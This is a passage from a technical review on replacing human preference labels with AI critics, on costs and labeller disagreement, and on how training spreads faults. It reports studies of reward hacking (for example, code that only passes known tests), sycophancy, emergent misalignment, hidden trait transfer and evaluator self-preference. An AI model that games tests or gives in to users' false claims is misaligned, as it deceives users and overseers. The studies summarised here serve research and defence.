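Even with well-chosen pairs, human labels added almost nothing when Xu and colleagues gave them no extra weight and kept all the doubtful AI labels in training. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels for conversations, the reward model reached 75.8% accuracy this way, compared with 75.7% with no human labels. When they gave the human labels extra weight and removed doubtful AI labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. The lack of weighting and filtering may explain why Lee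 and colleagues gained nothing by simply combining human and AI labels.

*ACT as Human* (2025) offers a more cautious way to decide how many labels people should review, based on tests with labelling tasks that include images. If the AI labels 75% of a sample correctly, people should review the 25% of labels most likely to be wrong, plus a 10% buffer because the model that looks for errors misses some. The buffer almost eliminated the remaining loss of accuracy on four of six datasets. Xu and colleagues could use fewer human labels because their reward model applied each correction to similar pairs.

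### How many AI labels replace a human one

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4, which read each pair twice, the second time with the summaries in reverse order. Labelling all 92,000 pairs would therefore cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with GPT-4. Banerjee and colleagues more recently estimated a larger difference, with a human label at $1.30 and an AI label at about 1 to 2 cents.

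Suppose that human labels are always right, and that an AI label is right with probability $p$ and its errors are random. Wrong labels cancel out some of the right ones, so an AI label carries on average only $2p - 1$ times the signal of a human label. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of AI labels needed to replace one human label is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

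With the agreement rates for PaLM 2, this gives 3.2 labels from the large critic, 4.4 from the small one and 15.5 from the extra-small one. At 6 cents each, 3.2 labels cost 19 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label. Labels from the extra-small critic would save money only if they cost less than about 4 cents each, which is likely for such a small model.

The calculation fails if the critic makes the same error again and again. Suppose 40% of people prefer the longer of two kinds of sleep plan, but an AI critic picks the longer one 60% of the time. A developer who estimates people's preference from $n$ labels has an expected squared error of

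$$\frac{0.24}{n} \text{ with human labels}, \qquad 0.2^2 + \frac{0.24}{n} \text{ with AI labels}.$$

Collecting more AI labels shrinks the second term but not the $0.2^2$, or 0.04. Six human labels bring the error down to 0.04, so seven, which cost less than $5, give a better estimate than any number of AI labels.

Lee and colleagues found signs of such repeated errors. They sampled several lines of reasoning from the large critic for each pair and averaged its verdicts. Using 16 samples instead of four changed its agreement with people by at most 0.4 points, and both did worse than a single verdict without random sampling. Averaging can remove random errors, so the critic probably made the remaining errors nearly every time. Using critics from different model families can reduce only the biases they don't share.

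People can share biases too. The English reward model from HelpSteer3 scored a short correct answer higher than a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect answer was long, this fell to 59.8%. The model was trained on human labels, so the labellers may have favoured longer answers. If so, more labels from the same people wouldn't correct the bias.

### What a human label is worth when people disagree

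A single human label is only one person's opinion. If two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, and each independently sides with the majority view with the same probability $p$ on every pair, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $p = 0.84$. Even a critic that always gave the majority view would therefore agree with a single labeller only 84% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raises the chance of finding that view to 93%, at three times the cost.

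This works when the disagreement comes from carelessness or from answers that are nearly equal. But people can also disagree because they have different values. Suppose a parent asks whether a six-year-old should sleep in the parents' bed, and 60% of labellers prefer an answer that advises against it while 40% prefer one that accepts it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the student was equally likely to give either answer before training, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the majority's answer by $e^{\log(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The student would then give that answer about 98% of the time.

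Collecting more human labels would only make the 60% estimate more precise. The split could come from two groups with settled views or from one group that finds the choice difficult, and the reward model doesn't distinguish between these cases. To find out which it is, developers would have to record who gave each label. They would still have to decide whether the student should follow the majority, present both views or ask about the family's preferences.

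*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that inconsistent feedback is most common in subjective tasks, but datasets often leave such cases out. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed best, then dropped the pair if those were still far apart. The agreement score after filtering was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the cases where people's values differ, so the high score isn't evidence that people agree in such cases.

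*PrivacyAlign* (2026) studies what personal information an AI agent should reveal, and it keeps more of the labellers' reasons. Labellers choose between two answers, mark whether each leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain their choice. An AI critic can read these notes when it scores new answers to the same prompt. A reward model can also be trained on the notes and then score answers without them. However, half of the prompts have only two labellers, too few to show how opinion divides between groups.

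### Expert advice and less common languages

An ordinary labeller comparing sleep plans for a user who has a heart condition and takes three prescription drugs may well prefer the plan that sounds more confident. An AI critic can make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment, but they did not test that recommendation.

The evidence on specialist labels is indirect. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's science and engineering pairs scored 78.4 on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench, while one trained only on the general pairs scored 77.1 and 69.7. The science set is about a quarter the size of the general one, so each specialist label may help more, but the two sets also use different prompts, and neither test measures advice to a patient. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still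 hiring specialists to label data in 2025. Those companies have some of the strongest AI critics, so they presumably find specialist labels useful even with those critics.

It is also unclear how much experts would add to an AI critic that marks medical answers against a rubric. The stronger critic in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment scored 80 out of 100 for agreement with experts. If two doctors would also score about 80 for agreement with each other, the critic has little room to improve, but if they would score 95, it still misses a lot. A developer can measure this agreement by having two doctors independently mark a sample of the critic's cases.

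In languages with little training data, the critic and the student probably both make more errors, so neither can be relied on to catch the other's. Only fluent speakers can check them, but few may be available. HelpSteer3 covers 13 languages besides English, all widely spoken. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the non-English part and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. Wang and colleagues chose the proportions to match an existing collection of ChatGPT conversations, so languages that few ChatGPT users wrote in are missing.

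The reward model trained on these languages had the highest RM-Bench score of the conventional reward models, but the student trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard, while the student trained with the English reward model scored 87.0. Arena-Hard is mostly in English, so these scores don't measure whether the labels improved conversation in the other languages. To find out, a developer would need fluent speakers to compare the student's answers in those languages before and after training.

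### Checking the critic and writing its instructions

Checking an AI critic takes far fewer human labels than replacing it with human labelers. If a critic agrees with people about 78% of the time, 264 labelled pairs are enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. At $0.67 per label, the check costs $177. A critic can do well on average but have a serious weakness in one task or language, so each important task or language needs its own sample.

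Xu and colleagues use an even smaller check to catch bad instructions to GPT-4o. Before the main labelling begins, people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from those where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. These should be the easiest pairs, so if people often disagree with GPT-4o on them, the developer should revise the instructions before paying for more labels.

AI models can help write the instructions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote the pair-specific guidelines that made the human labels more useful. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model also wrote the best medical rubrics, but it worked from reference answers, so people still supplied the expert knowledge.

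Giving the critic more detailed instructions doesn't always help. For summaries, a full description of what makes a good one raised the large PaLM 2 critic's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4%. For helpful conversation, a more detailed prompt made almost no difference (agreement was 67.8% with the short prompt and 67.6% with the long one).

Someone must also decide what the instructions should reward, as Anthropic did when it wrote the principles for Constitutional AI. HelpSteer3's coding guidelines called for readable code, and a reward model trained on its labels learned to reward style. A developer who wanted code that passes tests would have needed to change the guidelines, because a more accurate critic would only have followed them more closely.

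## Which faults does critique training spread or strengthen?

A critique loop can change behaviour that its instructions don't mention. In earlier experiments, some student models began to repeat themselves, and others learned to get credit from a weak critic for criteria they hadn't met. Sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) is harder to detect because it can increase even when almost none of the training examples show it. Training already sycophantic models on their own answers seldom makes them less sycophantic, although other faults often become rarer. Test scores can also be misleading, because an evaluator may give higher scores to models trained on its own answers.

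### Training a faulty model on its own answers

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model with a known fault trains on its own output. Their work at the UK AI Security Institute covers seven methods of consistency training, which pushes a model to agree with itself and needs no human labels. They used 108 faulty versions of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the methods follow the same steps:

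1. SFT on a set of bad examples gives the model a fault.
2. The faulty model answers new prompts. In self-refinement, it reviews its draft and writes an improved version. In self-rewarding, it scores its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front. The other three methods keep the most probable of several answers, the one that a separate ranking model prefers, or only answers that stay the same in another format.
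3. The model trains on the resulting answers with SFT. A test measures how common the fault is before and after this step.

The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts, such as a plain arithmetic question and the same question with a wrong guess from the user. They train the model to respond the same way to both.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only returns the expected results for known tests. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. The model may then give harmful answers about marriage or political power. To produce sycophancy, Africa and Mani used about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. The fourth fault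 was a false shortcut, treating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.

The table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the number of runs in which it fell. The last column leaves out the two methods that use pairs of prompts.

| Fault | Rate before | Fell, all seven methods | Fell, five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 runs (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) |
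| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| False shortcut | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) |

These counts add up to 682 runs, but the paper gives a total of 602. It reports 80 runs for the two prompt-pair methods in its text and 160 in its tables.

The sycophancy result is the clearest, since it holds with or without the prompt-pair methods. The evidence on reward hacking is weaker. The prompt-pair methods reduced it in 39 of 40 runs, but with the other five methods it fell only slightly more often than chance would predict. The prompt-pair methods may also have damaged the models. Models trained with them averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A badly damaged model may stop exploiting tests because it no longer can.

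Other researchers had found that the prompt-pair methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to how sycophantic the models were at the start. An ordinary model usually answers the plain question honestly, so training it to give the same answer under pressure helps. Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to plain questions were often sycophantic.

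### Is the selection to blame?

A method that keeps the best of several answers could strengthen a fault if faulty answers tend to score higher. Suppose a user claims that caffeine wears off within two hours, and the student agrees in half of its answers. Half of the answers score high and half score low, and the student agrees with the user in 70% of the high-scoring answers and 30% of the low-scoring ones. If the method draws three answers and keeps the best, at least one scores high seven times out of eight, so 65% of the training answers agree with the user. If agreement were equally common at both scores, the share would stay at 50%.

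Africa and Mani prove the general version. If $\eta(s)$ is the share of answers with score $s$ that have the fault, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates, then

$$P(\text{fault in the selected answer}) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})].$$

Selecting candidates by score amplifies a fault that is more common at higher scores, and drawing more candidates amplifies it further. Selection suppresses a fault that is rarer at higher scores and has no effect on one that is unrelated to the score.

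In most of the cases Africa and Mani checked, the rate of the fault varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. Selection should therefore have made little difference, but some of the changes were large. They also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for a reward-hacking Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Reward hacking fell about as much with one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, as with any larger number. They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training texts as a whole, which differ from what the model would usually write.

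A made-up case shows how such a shift could suppress a fault without any selection. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task in five ways, each 15% of the time, and solves it honestly 25% of the time. It cheats in 75% of its answers, but its most likely answer is the honest one. If it trains on its most likely answers, it will cheat less. By contrast, a sycophantic model that uses the same phrase of agreement 75% of the time would learn to agree even more often. Africa and Mani did find that sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of approval and praise, while reward hacks varied widely.

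They tested this explanation with a control in which the model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and then trained on those answers without scoring or revising them. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20, so neither selection nor revision is needed to reduce these faults.

For sycophancy, the control is harder to interpret. The average rate fell by 0.7 points in the control runs but rose by about 4 points with the five full methods, so Africa and Mani attribute the increase to selection and revision. But sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 control runs, hardly more often than with the full methods. When they compared matching runs, only one method was significantly worse than the control. Most of the full methods also sampled their answers at random, so they differed from the control in more than selection.

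When Africa and Mani had an outside critic, one of the Skywork reward models, choose among the student's answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. Training on a student's own answers can still reduce sycophancy if those answers don't give in to the user, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Instruction tuning and model size

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from models that had only been pretrained before Africa and Mani made them sycophantic. Consistency training raised the sycophancy rate by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Instruction tuning may therefore protect against this kind of amplification, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

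The results at 70 billion parameters are also tentative. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it had fallen in 58% of the comparable runs on smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, and sycophancy fell in four. The ten runs for each fault are not independent tests, because they apply five methods to the same two models with one random seed. Reward hacking may have risen because larger models carry out reward hacks more consistently, as Africa and Mani suggest, or because of something peculiar to the two faulty models used.

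A stronger model's answers didn't help either. Africa and Mani replaced part of the reward-hacking 8-billion-parameter model's training text with text from other models. Reward hacking barely fell when half the text came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it fell more than with the original text when half came from another 8-billion-parameter Llama. They tested only one faulty model this way, and they don't know the cause.

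### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Training on preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even when nobody intends it. Blank and colleagues measured this rise in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model during DPO. In their two-turn test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of right answers that the model then changes to wrong ones. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study could answer correctly.

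| Training of the 7B student | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| First SFT stage only | 12.5% |
| Then DPO on the full Olmo dataset | 31.6% |
| Then DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% |
| Then DPO on Qwen3-32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 38.1% |
| Then DPO on the same Qwen pairs, reversed | 0.6% |
| Then SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The reversed pairs are not a usable remedy. They lowered the student's MMLU accuracy to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original order, partly because the student often failed to name an option within the length limit.

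The preference data do not appear to favor answers that agree with the user. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. As rated by a judge model, the chosen answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

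The reward implied by DPO may explain why the student became far more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its data, according to Blank and colleagues. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the first model's probability for an answer divided by the second's. Anything the first model does relatively more often therefore earns a reward, which can be large even when the behaviour is uncommon in both models. Qwen3-32B abandons 13.6% of its right answers under pressure and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, a ratio of about 22, so giving in would earn a reward of about 3.1.

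They trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models, and the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The larger model is sometimes less sycophantic. OLMo 2 32B gives in less often than OLMo 2 7B, and a student trained to prefer the 32B model's answers stayed at 11.9%. The ratio predicts the outcome well but doesn't explain how a student learns to give in from texts that contain almost no examples of it.

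### What reduces the transfer

Blank and colleagues tried several remedies. Switching to any of six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected answers didn't help, with sycophancy rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy did not reduce it either, so the signal must be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on fewer pairs limited the rise, to 14.3% with 10,000 pairs and 27.3% with 50,000. But the student's ability to tell chosen from rejected answers followed nearly the same curve, so it also learned less of what the pairs were meant to teach.

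The more promising remedy is to have a judge choose from the answers of many models. The Tülu 3 student had a sycophancy rate of 11.4% after SFT and 7.0% after DPO on judged pairs. With the same prompts but answers from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%. Judged pairs still raised Olmo's rate by 8.6 points, probably because capable models tend to be more sycophantic and write more of the winning answers. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend using chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. They tested only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on factual multiple-choice questions.

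The low starting rates also depend on how the user objects. When the user named a wrong option, the Olmo student accepted it 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Preventing the increase during DPO would not fix this weakness.

### Traits carried by labels and scores

A critic may pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), biased judges passed behavioural traits to neutral students through labels that recorded only which answer was better. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the same risk when the judge gives scores instead. The judge is a copy of the student's base model that favours one animal, and it scores lists of numbers or invented words that the student writes. Another student trains with a judge that favours a different animal, and comparing the two students separates the judge's influence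 from changes that training would cause in any student.

A critic could pass on a harmful trait in the same way as a love of elephants, and reading the labels wouldn't reveal it. Hidden transfer isn't always easy to produce, though. Africa and Mani tried to include a related form of it as a fifth fault but dropped it because it worked in fewer than five of their 25 attempts.

### Evaluators that favour their own students

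If the evaluator is related to the model that supplied the training data, it can make a student look better than it is. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers with SFT, then had the same three models compare the students. On AlpacaEval 2, the results for two of the students were:

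| Evaluator | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The answers were the same in both rows, so a researcher could report either student as the winner by choosing the evaluator. Li and colleagues measure this preference leakage by how far each evaluator's win rate for its own student exceeds the two evaluators' average for that student. GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher in relative terms. Gemini's figure for its own student is 16.9% above that student's average, so the leakage score here is 18.4%, the mean of the two. Across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the score was 23.6% for this pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage therefore depends on which models are involved, and seems strongest when their styles differ.

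Leakage also depends on how closely the teacher and evaluator are related. When the teacher was a model already trained on the evaluator's answers, leakage was still about 20%. It was 8.9% for closely related models in the same family and 2.8% for more distant versions. Leakage was highest in the smallest students, perhaps because they mainly learn surface features such as formatting.

Leakage was 23.6% when the student was trained with SFT on the evaluator's answers, but only 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on pairs the evaluator had judged. In this experiment, then, using one model as both critic and evaluator was a smaller problem than using one model as both teacher and evaluator. Leakage may have favoured SFT on GPT-4's answers in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, though this experiment can't show by how much.

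Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on public leaderboards. The Vicuna models, which were trained on answers from OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the evaluator, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. The shift is small and covers only three models, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways.

The evaluators don't seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing. A small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini evaluators from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human judgements, GPT-4's errors favoured related models by 17.8 points. Telling it to be impartial didn't help (18.3 points), but correcting its verdicts with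 a separate set of human-labelled examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

Self-preference, an evaluator's bias towards its own answers, may be smaller than earlier studies suggested. An evaluator that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes pick its own by mistake, without favouring it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made the choices. Labelling a set as the evaluator's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label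 was true.

Some bias remains even with detailed criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on both HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, evaluators using rubrics favoured their own answers more when those answers were long. Long answers are harder to check, so an evaluator's preferences can affect the result more.

### Checks after each round of training

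The two-turn sycophancy test is easy to run because a program can score it. About 200 questions are enough to detect a rise from 12.5% to 25%, and 1,000 are enough to detect a rise of 5 percentage points. The test should include some objections that name a wrong answer and some that don't. It should also include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user is right, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

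Developers should run the same test on the models that will write the chosen and rejected answers. If the model writing the chosen answers gives in far more often than the other, developers can replace one of them before paying for the training run. Reading or filtering the finished pairs is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Testing for reward hacking requires tasks with hidden tests, and testing for emergent misalignment requires open questions on subjects outside the training data. A developer who plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model can't rely on results from an 8-billion-parameter one, since the direction of the effect may change with size. Training one copy of the model on its own unselected answers can also help identify the cause of a fault. If the fault increases with the full method but not in that copy, selection or revision is the likely cause, and changing the critic may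 help. Both versions need training runs with several random seeds, because the results varied widely from run to run.

The evaluator used to measure win rates should come from a different model family than the teacher and the critic, and it shouldn't see which model wrote each answer. A second evaluator from another family can show whether the ranking depends on the choice of evaluator. If the two disagree, people need to judge a sample of the answer pairs.

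Each new version also needs to be compared with the model from before the first round. If sycophancy rises by 4 points per round and the test can only detect rises of 5 points or more, comparing each version only with the previous one will miss the increase, even when it totals 12 points after three rounds.
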